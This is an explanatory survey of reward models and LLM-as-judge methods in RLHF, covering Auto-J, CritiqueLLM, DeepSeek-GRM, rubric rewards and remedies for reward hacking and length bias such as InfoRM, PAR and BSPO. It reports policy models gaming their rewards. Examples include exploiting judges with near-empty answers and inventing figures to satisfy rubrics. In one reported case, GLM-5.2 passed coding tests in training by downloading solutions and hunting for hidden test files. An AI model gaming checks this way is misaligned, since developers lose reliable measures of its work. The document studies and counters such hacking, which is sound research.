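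Li and colleagues used Auto-J's ratings for best-of-n selection but did not train a policy model on them. They sampled 32 answers to each of 116 queries, let either Auto-J or the ordinary reward model choose one, and had GPT-4 rate the chosen answers out of 10. The two performed about equally. With Llama 2 Chat 7B writing the answers, Auto-J's choices averaged 8.34 and the reward model's 8.42. With Vicuna 7B, another open chat model, the averages were 7.97 and 7.94.

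Even this comparison favors Auto-J, because GPT-4 graded the test and had also written the ratings Auto-J learned from. A judge trained on those ratings may also learn GPT-4's preference for longer answers, and grading with GPT-4 is unlikely to reveal this. The check against human labels covered the comparisons between answers but not the single-answer ratings, which served as the rewards. *Self-Judge* (2024) describes Auto-J as distilled from GPT-4 and proposes training a judge without any GPT-4 scores.

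A written critique gives people a chance to find mistakes in an evaluation that a score alone would hide. In one example from the Auto-J paper, a reply about grilling salmon gives the heat and the number of minutes for each side. Auto-J's critique lists a lack of specific temperatures or cooking times as a main shortcoming, even though it quotes the cooking times in the next sentence. It rates the reply 5 out of 10. In training, however, a program extracts the score and nobody reads most of the critiques. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) found that open-source critique models often made factual errors.

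### CritiqueLLM and critiques as feedback

A month after Auto-J, researchers at Tsinghua and Zhipu released CritiqueLLM (Ke, Wen et al., 2023), which they trained from a ChatGLM model with 6 billion parameters. They also took their training data from GPT-4, but they thought that simply asking it for judgments produced vague critiques, especially when it had no reference answer.

They therefore began with a reference answer to each query, which GPT-4 wrote and people checked and corrected where necessary. GPT-4 graded other models' answers against these references, then combined pairs of the critiques into comparisons. It also rewrote critiques to remove mentions of the reference while keeping the details the reference had brought out. To get comparisons without a reference, the team did these two steps in both orders and dropped the 7.7% of cases where the verdicts differed. The whole process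 produced about 36,000 training examples.

In the CritiqueLLM study, explanations improved accuracy. Removing them from the training data lowered agreement with human preferences from 70.6% to 60.2% with a reference, and from 58.8% to 51.6% without one. This conflicts with the Auto-J result. One possible reason is that CritiqueLLM's explanations contained information from the references, so removing them took away facts as well as reasoning, but neither paper tests this.

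CritiqueLLM is better at comparing chatbots than at scoring individual answers. Ke and colleagues compared eight chatbots by their average CritiqueLLM scores on AlignBench. These averages had a correlation with human ratings of 0.995 when CritiqueLLM was given reference answers and 0.954 when it wasn't. For individual answers to the same question, the correlations were only 0.555 and 0.366, compared with 0.629 and 0.523 for GPT-4. Averaging removes most of CritiqueLLM's errors, so the model is useful for leaderboards, and Shanghai AI Laboratory used it this way to test InternLM2. But reinforcement learning needs reliable scores for individual answers, usually without a reference answer, and CritiqueLLM did worst in that setting.

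Ke and colleagues also tried the critiques as feedback, without training any model on them. ChatGPT revised its answers using CritiqueLLM's critiques, and GPT-4 scored the answers before and after. The average score rose from 6.385 to 6.530, nearly as much as with GPT-4's critiques (6.545). When ChatGPT criticised its own answers, the average fell to 6.300.

However, CritiqueLLM's critiques lowered the scores in logic, mathematics and advanced Chinese. The researchers examined the errors and found that the critiques had misjudged the reasoning. Even GPT-4's critiques reduced the logic score from 5.318 to 4.455. On these tasks, a wrong critique can do more damage than a wrong score because the model rewrites a correct step to follow it.

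The researchers acknowledged that CritiqueLLM, like other judges of its kind, favours text from models that share its base model. They suggested combining judges built on different base models. This is practical for a leaderboard, but would take a lot of compute in training, where the reward has to score every answer.

### DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles

In April 2025, DeepSeek and Tsinghua published a judge designed as a reward model from the start. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that an ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score every time it runs, so extra computation doesn't improve the score. A generative model can write several different critiques and combine the results.

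DeepSeek-GRM is a model built on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. It reads a query with one or more answers and writes principles for judging the answers. For a request to explain a neuroscience course through analogies, sensible principles might be accuracy, coverage and how well the analogies work. The model then writes a critique based on these principles and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had also used written principles, but people chose them in advance and they were the same for every query.

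In an early experiment on a set of hard chat comparisons, Gemma chose the better answer 59.1% of the time. Principles it wrote itself raised this to 64.0%. The researchers then had GPT-4o write principles and kept those that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. With these, Gemma reached 68.0%. GPT-4o's own accuracy changed little, from 76.1% without principles to 75.9% with its own and 77.8% with the filtered ones. The filtered results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers used the correct verdicts to choose the principles. Still, the experiment suggested that good principles help and that a model has to learn to write them.

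Self-principled critique tuning teaches this in two stages. The first, rejective fine-tuning, is a form of rejection sampling. For each query, a larger DeepSeek model makes three attempts at writing principles, critiques and scores. The team discards every attempt that doesn't score the labelled best answer highest, and drops the query as too easy if all three attempts succeed. The model also makes one attempt after being told which answer is best. This recovers some hard queries, but the resulting critiques sometimes skip the analysis, particularly on reasoning tasks. The team then trains Gemma on about 186,000 of the surviving examples, mixed with about a million ordinary instructions.

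The next stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the judge itself is the policy model. For a query with several answers, the reward for a judgment is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_b > S_i \text{ for every other answer } i \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $S_b$ is the judge's score for the answer labelled best. Scores of 8 for that answer and 6 for the other earn 1, while a tie at 8 earns −1. A simple rule can therefore train a judge of open-ended writing, provided somebody has already labelled which answer is better.

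Those labels came from existing preference datasets, including an earlier Skywork collection, and the team relabelled part of one dataset because of its poor quality. So written critiques do not remove the labelling problems that Fudan and Skywork worked on. The rule also checks only the verdict, so a critique full of false claims earns the full reward if it ranks the right answer first. Training therefore makes critiques useful for reaching a verdict but not necessarily true.

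The KL penalty mattered in this training too. Liu and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 and found that training was most stable at 0.08. When the weight was too small, the judge tended to collapse on a few parts of the benchmarks, such as the harmlessness comparisons.

Both stages improved the model's average accuracy on four sets of comparisons. The finished model scored 69.9, compared with 68.8 without reinforcement learning and 68.7 with reinforcement learning but no rejection-sampled critiques. Leaving out the principles lowered the score more, to 67.5.

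### Voting over several critiques

DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers many times, shuffling their order and writing new principles each time. Voting then adds up the scores:

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is the score of answer $i$ in judgment $j$, and $k$ is the number of judgments. Besides averaging out errors, the sum separates answers more finely. One judgment has only ten possible scores, so good answers often tie, but four judgments can add up to anything from 4 to 40.

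Some critiques are simply bad, and voting counts them like the rest. The team therefore trained a meta reward model to predict whether a judgment is correct. It reads the principles and critique and gives them a score of its own, and only the better half of the judgments vote. Suppose DeepSeek-GRM judges answers A and B four times:

| Judgment | Score for A | Score for B | Meta reward |
|---|---|---|---|
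| 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 0.3 |

With plain voting, B wins by 26 to 25. If the meta reward model keeps only the first two judgments, A wins by 15 to 11. In a case like this, the meta reward model decides the outcome by choosing which critiques to trust. People can still read the critiques, but the meta reward model is an ordinary scoring model and gives no reasons for its choice.

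The average accuracy on the four benchmarks rose with the number of judgments:

| Judgments | Plain voting | With the meta reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 71.3, and Nemotron-4, a conventional reward model with 340 billion parameters, scored 70.5. Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary critique-writing judge from the same base model to pick the better of two answers. It gained only 0.6 points from eight judgments, while DeepSeek-GRM gained 2.7. Most of the benefit of plain voting came from the first eight judgments.

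The gain of 4.9 points at 32 judgments partly reflects a low baseline. The single judgment in the table was sampled randomly, because voting needs varied judgments. When DeepSeek-GRM instead always chose the most probable next token, one judgment scored 69.9. Compared with that score, 32 judgments add 1.1 points with plain voting and 2.9 with the meta reward model.

### Where the written judge was better and worse

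The averages also conceal large differences between benchmarks. Liu and colleagues trained a conventional reward model from the same Gemma base on nearly the same preference data:

| Benchmark | Conventional reward model | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench (chat, safety, reasoning) | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| RMB (helpfulness, harmlessness) | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
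| PPE, crowdsourced preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE, correct answers | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |

The conventional model's results on RMB support the complaint that a single score transfers poorly. It picked the more helpful of two answers 83.0% of the time, but the more harmless one only 51.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. DeepSeek-GRM scored 80.5% on helpfulness and 76.1% on harmlessness, so its advantage is that it does acceptably on both.

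The conventional model still predicted the crowd's preferences better than DeepSeek-GRM did even with 32 filtered judgments, and predicting people's preferences is what reward models are traditionally used for in RLHF. It was also better at picking correct answers to mathematics, coding and knowledge questions. Liu and colleagues thought that the conventional model might pick up hidden features of good reasoning, while a model that writes critiques has to work through the solution. DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on these questions rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when it was given the correct answer as a reference.

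Liu and colleagues argue that sampling more judgments can improve results more than using a larger model. On Reward Bench, their 671-billion-parameter judge scored 88.4, while the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5 with 32 votes and 89.8 with eight filtered votes. But part of the smaller model's advantage comes from its extra training. The team lacked the computing resources to do more with the larger versions, which had no reinforcement learning and trained on only 50,000 rejection-sampled examples. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model the same size as the largest judge, scored 84.9 without this kind of training, but on a sample of just 300 comparisons. The results show that voting can make up for a smaller model on this benchmark, though it might not beat a large judge trained in the same way.

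The main practical objection is the amount of computation required. A conventional reward model reads an answer and outputs a score in one pass, while DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles and critique token by token, and voting multiplies that work by 8 or 32. Running the judgments in parallel can limit the delay but doesn't reduce the computation. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that this inefficiency hinders large-scale use in online reinforcement learning. They left training a policy model with DeepSeek-GRM to future work, so all their evidence concerns how well it judges fixed answers.

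### What production models disclose

Chinese companies nevertheless adopted rewards of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* gives a research report as an example of work that no simple test can check. For such tasks, the model judges its own output against rubrics, lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. The model compares its answers in pairs, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of reading notes. The newsletter article *Born To Be Agentic* reports that the rewards for mathematics and code came from existing solutions or unit tests instead.

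A model that grades itself could learn to give high scores to whatever it writes. To prevent this, Moonshot tied the judge to tasks with known results. According to Guo's (2025) summary, the judge evaluates subjective qualities only after it has performed well on objective tasks. This makes sense if skill at judging code and mathematics carries over to judging prose, and the DeepSeek-GRM experiments offer some support for that. When Liu and colleagues removed the mathematics comparisons from the training data, accuracy on the hard chat comparisons fell from 78.3% to 70.4%. But a judge that can tell which chat answer is better may still favour its own style, and unit tests can't correct that bias.

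DeepSeek used separate models to score R1's helpfulness and safety, but by December 2025 it was scoring general tasks with a generative reward model that uses a separate rubric for each prompt. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines training on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning, and uses rules to check the outcomes of the reasoning and agent tasks.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models from post-training. For tasks that are hard to verify, its developers wrote rubrics to accompany the training prompts, and the policy model itself serves as the judge. Reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to evaluate. DeepSeek expects the model's reasoning ability to make its scores more robust, and reports that this approach performs better while needing only a small, varied set of human annotations.

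This arrangement removes the need to train a separate reward model. It also reduces an old problem in RLHF, where the judge falls behind the answers it has to score, because the judge now improves along with the policy model. However, the bias that Ke and colleagues described becomes harder to avoid, because a judge that favours text from its own base model now scores only such text. If the model has learned something false, it can both repeat the error in its answers and reward it. The human annotations are the obvious safeguard, so their quality matters more as their number falls. DeepSeek's description of the method doesn't compare it with a conventional reward model or a separate judge, so outsiders can't tell how much of V4's performance comes from it.

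Rubrics are more transparent than a single score because developers can read the criteria before training and see which ones an answer met. But the criteria can be wrong. For example, a rubric for a factual question might give points for a specific figure and a confident conclusion. If the documents supplied with the question don't contain the figure, a model earns more points by inventing one than by answering honestly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by language models for this fault, using questions that can't be answered from the supplied evidence. It treats how easily a policy model could exploit a rubric as a safety property of the rubric generator.

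### Judges that accept empty answers

Language models used as judges can also fail much more crudely, by accepting answers with almost no content as correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent AI Lab and three American universities, found this failure in many models. The researchers discovered it when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply, two of the warning signs that Fudan had advised practitioners to watch. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, was rewarding text that contained no reasoning.

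The judges in these experiments had an easier task than DeepSeek-GRM. They saw a question, the correct answer and a response, and only had to decide whether the response matched the answer. Some strong open models still accepted trivial text in more than half of the cases. The leading commercial models made this mistake less often. Larger judges were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict or taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably help, and both sometimes made the problem worse. This is a concern for generative reward models, which depend on those two techniques, although Zhao and colleagues tested judges that had no special training in writing critiques. Voting removes errors that vary from one judgment to the next, but not a weakness that all the judgments share. Comparing several answers at once, as Kimi K2 and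 DeepSeek-GRM do, may help somewhat because an empty answer looks poor beside a full one, but it would stop helping once all the policy model's answers were empty.

Retraining worked much better. The team took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each one off before any substantive content, labelled the fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Judges trained on this mixture almost never accepted trivial text, including kinds absent from the training data. They did not become too strict either, and the smaller judge's verdicts on real answers still closely matched people's.

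The InternLM2 team had repaired its reward model in a similar way, by adding examples of each exploit it found. This works for faults that somebody has noticed. A full-length answer with a plausible mistake is harder to judge, and the critiques from Auto-J and CritiqueLLM show how easily a judge can misread one. Zhao and colleagues left open whether phrases from later in a solution, such as those suggesting the writer has checked the result, can also mislead judges.

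## Where reward hacking and length bias can best be prevented

Tencent's researchers and the InternLM2 team, with its fast path, made their fixes in the training data. Other Chinese groups intervened at later stages, changing the reward model's design, how training uses its scores, or the rule that updates the policy model.

They differ partly because reward hacking has more than one cause. Some hacking exploits a false preference, such as one for long answers, that the reward model learned from its labels, and some begins only when the policy model produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

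### How researchers measure overoptimization

To see when training begins to do harm, researchers need a second measure of quality that they trust more than the reward. In OpenAI's 2022 study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the "gold" reward model that stood in for people also labelled the comparisons that trained a "proxy" reward model. The policy model trained against the proxy, and the gold model then scored the results. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

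$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Here KL is the divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks where $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.4, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.79, and the gain falls to zero at about 148. If $b$ is 0.3, the peak moves to about 106 and the gain there rises to 3.09. OpenAI varied the size of the proxy while holding the policy model at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, and found that it could keep $a$ constant and vary only $b$. A larger proxy delays the decline but does not prevent it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that OpenAI also varied the amount of preference data but gave no explicit law for its effect.

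Training without a reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. Length bias is therefore only one source of reward hacking, and correcting it may leave others in place.

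A gold reward model makes these experiments affordable, but its labels are more consistent than people's. Other studies use a strong language model as the judge, and a few also use human judges.

### Taking length out of the data or out of the reward model

Zhipu had balanced its preference pairs so that longer answers won half the time at every difference in length. DeepSeek corrected for length more loosely when it built the data for R1's helpfulness reward model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the team kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. The team then matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers approximately across the whole dataset. Longer answers could still win most pairs with a large difference in length, as long as shorter answers won elsewhere. DeepSeek published no comparison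 with unmatched data.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan (2023) trained a second model to capture length bias instead of changing the data. Their paper, *Loose lips sink ships*, uses a product of experts, which multiplies the outputs of two models and trains them together on the preference pairs. The main expert has 7 billion parameters. The other has only 560 million and a higher learning rate, because small models that learn fast tend to pick up simple patterns. The researchers also added random noise to the smaller model's input, which blurs the meaning of an answer but doesn't change its length.

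Suppose the small expert gives the longer answer an 80% chance of winning because of its length, while the main expert still gives it 50%. Multiplying their probabilities for each answer and rescaling gives a combined prediction of 80%. If the annotator chose the longer answer, this prediction is already mostly right, so the main expert receives a training signal of 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it would receive alone. If the annotator chose the shorter answer, the signal is 0.8. The main expert therefore learns most from choices that length cannot explain. PPO then uses only the main expert.

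Both the new method and the ordinary PPO baseline used a KL weight of 0.05 and clipped rewards. Starting from Alpaca, ordinary PPO lengthened the average answer from 513 to 689 (probably characters, since no answer could exceed 512 tokens), while PPO with the main expert lengthened it to 586. The method prevented about 60% of the growth. Counting ties as half, human judges preferred its answers to ordinary PPO's 57.5% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred them 59.6% of the time. Shen and colleagues say the number of samples in the human evaluation was limited.

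It's less clear that the small expert learned only length. In tests with BLOOMZ models, it predicted 66.6% of the human labels, compared with 67.5% for the main expert. Either length and other surface patterns explain most of the labels, or the small expert also learned something about content, in which case training would have pushed the main expert less to learn it. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.39 to 0.24 with BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 with LLaMA.

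A side experiment in the same study supports controlling length in the policy update. When summarising Reddit posts, PPO without a KL penalty produced summaries with an average length of 220. An ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 reduced the average to 51 without any change to the reward model, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% to 42%.

### InfoRM and the outliers it exposes

Fudan's method requires a guess about which bias matters. InfoRM is instead designed to remove every feature that doesn't help predict preferences. A team led from Wuhan University introduced it in 2024 and extended it in October 2025 in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025).

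An ordinary reward model computes its score from everything the language model has encoded about an answer. InfoRM first compresses that information into a short list of numbers $s$, each drawn from a bell curve whose mean and variance depend on the answer, and computes the score from $s$. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(s_w)-r(s_l)\big) + \kappa \sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}} \text{KL}\big[\,p(s\mid x,y)\ \|\ \psi(s)\,\big]$$

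where $\psi$ is a fixed bell curve centred on zero. The second term charges the model for information. If $\psi$ has a variance of 1, a number with mean 0 and variance 1 costs nothing, but it is pure noise and tells the model nothing about the answer. A number with mean 2 and variance 0.25 identifies the answer much more precisely and costs about 2.3. The model gains by paying only for features that improve its predictions.

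This filter removes features that are irrelevant to the labels. If annotators choose the longer answer more often, length helps predict their choices, so InfoRM may keep it. The filter is better suited to removing accidental patterns in the training data. Consistent with this, InfoRM and an ordinary reward model were about equally accurate on test pairs from Anthropic's data, but on the separate Reward Bench test, the Llama 2 version of InfoRM reached 68.7% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for the ordinary model.

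The compressed representation also turned out to be useful for detecting reward hacking. Miao and colleagues measured how far each answer lay from the SFT model's answers:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-m)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(s-m)}$$

where $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the SFT answers. With a single number, $D$ is just the distance in standard deviations. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they were excessively cautious, off target, or verbose and repetitive, and these answers were consistently outliers in tests on four language models. The team then tracked the share of answers so far out that chance would produce them less than 1% of the time. This share stayed low early in training and rose sharply when hacking began. Unlike Fudan's warning metrics, it works only with InfoRM, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked answers.

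The researchers then subtracted a multiple of $D$ from the reward, so that the detector also constrains the policy model. The policy model can still choose different words from the SFT model as long as the compressed meaning stays within the usual range, whereas a KL penalty penalizes the change in wording itself. But a new and better kind of answer could also be an outlier, and it can't be distinguished from a hacked one by distance alone.

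GPT-4 compared the resulting assistants with one trained by PPO on an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The table gives InfoRM's percentages of wins and losses on Anthropic's prompts:

| Language model | InfoRM, helpfulness | InfoRM, harmlessness | With distance penalty, helpfulness | With distance penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64–10 | 35–28 | 66–10 | 43–16 |
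| Mistral 7B | 71–9 | 38–33 | 76–9 | 45–20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62–15 | 30–38 | 65–11 | 34–27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63–12 | 25–27 | 71–7 | 42–19 |

On helpfulness, changing the reward model worked much better than penalising KL divergence. On harmlessness, InfoRM without a constraint on the policy model did worse than the KL penalty with Qwen and slightly worse with Llama 3. It beat the KL penalty on all four models only when combined with the distance penalty. The KL baseline may also have done poorly on helpfulness because its weight was too high for those prompts.

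GPT-4 judged every comparison and also decided which answers counted as hacked, so anything it consistently misses would affect both results. The distance penalty also helped less when hacking was less of a risk. With twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts in training, InfoRM with the penalty beat plain InfoRM by only 26% to 24% on helpfulness and 29% to 20% on harmlessness.

### Bounding the reward

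A third remedy keeps the reward model and changes what PPO does with its scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score with

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is an answer from the reference model. The team, from the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, Berkeley, the Chinese company StepFun and Fudan, calls the method Preference as Reward, or PAR. Zhipu had already subtracted a reference answer's score. The new part is the sigmoid, which turns the difference into the reward model's predicted chance that a person prefers the new answer to the reference. PPO therefore maximises the quantity that the reward model learned to predict, instead of the raw score.

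An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. Raising its score by 1 point adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 5 points above the reference to 6 adds only 0.004. Training therefore pushes the policy model strongly to improve at first, and hardly at all toward extreme scores later. A bounded reward also makes the value model's task easier, because it no longer has to predict rare, very large numbers.

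Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other remedies, three of which were applied to the reward model. All the runs used PPO on Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and a KL weight of 0.005. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 judged each model's answers against the SFT model's, and the win rate was adjusted for length. The SFT model's answers had an average length of 899.

| Remedy | Where it acts | Win rate (%) | Average length |
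|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.1 | 2,008 |
| ODIN, which separates length from quality | Reward model | 0.0 | 3,672 |
| Squared penalty in training | Reward model | 0.0 | 1,868 |
| WARM, which averages the weights of five reward models | Reward model | 60.7 | 1,073 |
| Dividing by the running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | Reward shape | 0.0 | 3,183 |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running mean | Reward shape | 0.0 | 3,096 |
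| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | Reward shape | 47.6 | 1,556 |
| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | Reward shape | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| PAR | Reward shape | 70.8 | 1,207 |

ODIN, the only method in the comparison designed to remove length bias, had the worst result for length. It trains two scores together, one that tracks length and one that doesn't, and uses only the second in PPO. Answers in this run still grew to four times their original length, so a reward model that ignores length on ordinary answers can evidently stop ignoring it once PPO has changed the answers.

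Clipping failed even though Fudan had recommended normalising and clipping rewards. A probable reason is that the running mean rises with the policy model's scores, which raises the clipping limit. PAR's reference answers stay the same because they come from a frozen model. Fudan also used a KL weight with its clipping that was ten times as high as the one in this comparison.

That low weight matters because the KL penalty could have been a serious competitor. When the researchers raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward fell and the win rate improved, much as it did when they capped the reward. The table does not include a well-tuned KL penalty. Every method was also tested after the same amount of training, which puts those that would have done well with early stopping at a large disadvantage. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the win rate of the best saved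 model. Its main benefit is that good performance lasts longer, so a developer who stops training at roughly the right time still has a good model.

PAR's advantage also depends on the model. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, ordinary PPO collapsed after about 2,600 steps with Gemma 2 9B and later than that with Llama 3.1 8B, while PAR kept both stable. With Qwen3 4B, both methods improved gradually and neither collapsed. PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no value model to destabilise.

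As a check on GPT-5-nano, the automatic judge in these later experiments, two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons. One preferred the PAR model's answer 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, while GPT-5-nano picked it 68.5% of the time. This supports using the automatic judge to evaluate PAR, but the check did not compare PAR with any other remedy.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every component added to a reward gives the policy model something new to exploit. This applies to bonuses and penalties for particular features, but much less to PAR, which adds no new criterion. PAR's sigmoid always rises with the score, so it leaves the ranking of answers to a prompt unchanged and cannot correct a wrong ranking.

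### Keeping the policy model on familiar ground

The KL penalty measures distance from the SFT model, but whether that distance is harmful depends on whether the reward model can still judge the answers. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), Dai, Chen and colleagues at Zhejiang University, Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence therefore proposed a limit based on the text used to train the reward model.

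Their reward model keeps its original output for predicting the next word and adds a second output for the score. It learns both from the same preference data, so it can estimate how likely each token would be in that data. A token counts as supported if its estimated probability is above zero. (A language model gives every token some probability, so in practice the rule needs a small cutoff.)

The method, BSPO, changes the targets from which the value model learns. If $s$ is the text so far, $a$ the next token, $r$ the reward for that step and $Q$ the reward expected from there on, then, leaving out the discount on later rewards, the target is

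$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if the token is supported} \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the text and token that follow, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. Suppose a strange phrase leads to an answer that the reward model scores very highly. Ordinary PPO makes the phrase more likely. Under BSPO, its first unsupported token has the lowest possible value whatever score follows, so training makes that token less likely. Supported tokens keep their usual values as long as the policy model stays among them, whereas a KL penalty also discourages good answers that happen to differ from the SFT model's.

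To check the assumption behind this, the researchers collected answers from their training runs and measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on pairs of them. It agreed 75.9% of the time when the answers contained only supported tokens and 58.1% when they didn't. The share of answers containing unsupported tokens grew during training.

In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 served as the gold model and relabelled 30,000 comparisons to train three proxies with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. The experiment used Alpaca-7B as the policy model and compared BSPO with PPO without a KL penalty, with one, and with a limit on the reward, as well as with two ways of combining four reward models. BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three proxies, and its gold score kept rising as the proxy score rose. With most of the other methods, the gold score eventually fell.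 The policy could also move further from the starting model without losing quality under BSPO than under a KL penalty.

Dai and colleagues prove that their method, BSPO, improves steadily until it finds the policy that the reward model scores highest among those using only supported tokens. But the reward model's preferences differed from the gold model's on about a quarter of even the supported pairs. Length bias can therefore survive. The preference data contains many long answers made of ordinary words, so BSPO does not discourage them. The researchers acknowledge that BSPO assumes a well-trained reward model, and that people's preferences vary more than a gold model's.

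### Using learned rewards later, or not at all

DeepSeek avoided much of the problem by restricting where it used a learned reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using rules alone on reasoning tasks because a learned reward model can be hacked, and because retraining one to keep up with the policy model takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline.

For general requests, which rules can't check, DeepSeek did use reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. It found that more steps with a preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Programming tests are useful for detecting this because the reward model doesn't influence how they are scored, but they can't be used to tell whether answers to general requests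 have also become worse.

The short exposure to preference rewards was apparently enough to improve R1. During the final stage, its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. The rule-based rewards ran throughout the stage, so not all of the gain comes from the preference rewards. To limit length bias, DeepSeek showed the AlpacaEval judge only the final answer, without the reasoning. R1 also tied for first in a public ranking that is based on users' votes and adjusts for length and style. These results support stopping early, but DeepSeek did not publish a comparison of different numbers of steps.

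Rules can also fail. Zhipu disclosed in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 had passed coding tests in training by downloading solutions from GitHub and searching for hidden test files, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. Zhipu added a rule-based filter to flag suspicious actions and a language model to judge each one. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the system blocks the actions it judges to be shortcuts.

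### How far the remedies have competed

The four main studies hold different things fixed and trust different judges:

| Study | Where the remedy acts | Shared by the methods compared | Judge of quality | Rivals from other parts of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Reward model | PPO with a KL weight of 0.05 | People and GPT-4 | None |
| Miao and colleagues | Reward model, then policy update | PPO, preference data and prompts | GPT-4 | KL penalty |
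| Fu and colleagues | Reward shape | PPO with a KL weight of 0.005, preference data | DeepSeek-V3 | Three reward-model remedies |
| Dai and colleagues | Policy update | Starting model and gold-labelled data | Gold reward model | Combined reward models, limited reward |

None of the four studies compares Fudan's two experts, InfoRM, PAR and BSPO in one experiment. Their results can't be compared directly either, because the same remedy performs differently in different settings. WARM raised the win rate in Fu and colleagues' run from 0.1% to 60.7%. In Miao and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, InfoRM beat WARM by 61% to 12% on helpfulness and beat an unmodified reward model by 59% to 14%, so WARM seems to have made no improvement there. Fu and colleagues' run had collapsed completely without a remedy, which left far more room for improvement.

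The KL penalty is the only remedy that appears in all four studies, and it did better than its critics suggest. It kept summaries short in Fudan's side experiment, beat unrestrained InfoRM on some harmlessness prompts and raised the win rate in Fu and colleagues' runs. A new method should have to beat a KL penalty with a carefully chosen weight before a developer accepts the extra complexity. BSPO comes closest to passing this test because its team tried several weights, though they judged the results only with a gold model.

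The methods can also be combined. InfoRM improved when its developers added a restraint on the policy model, and PAR can use the scores of any reward model. If training collapses because of extreme scores, bounding the reward is the easiest remedy to try, since it needs no retraining and only one reference answer per prompt. If the policy model drifts into strange text, a limit such as BSPO's addresses the cause directly.

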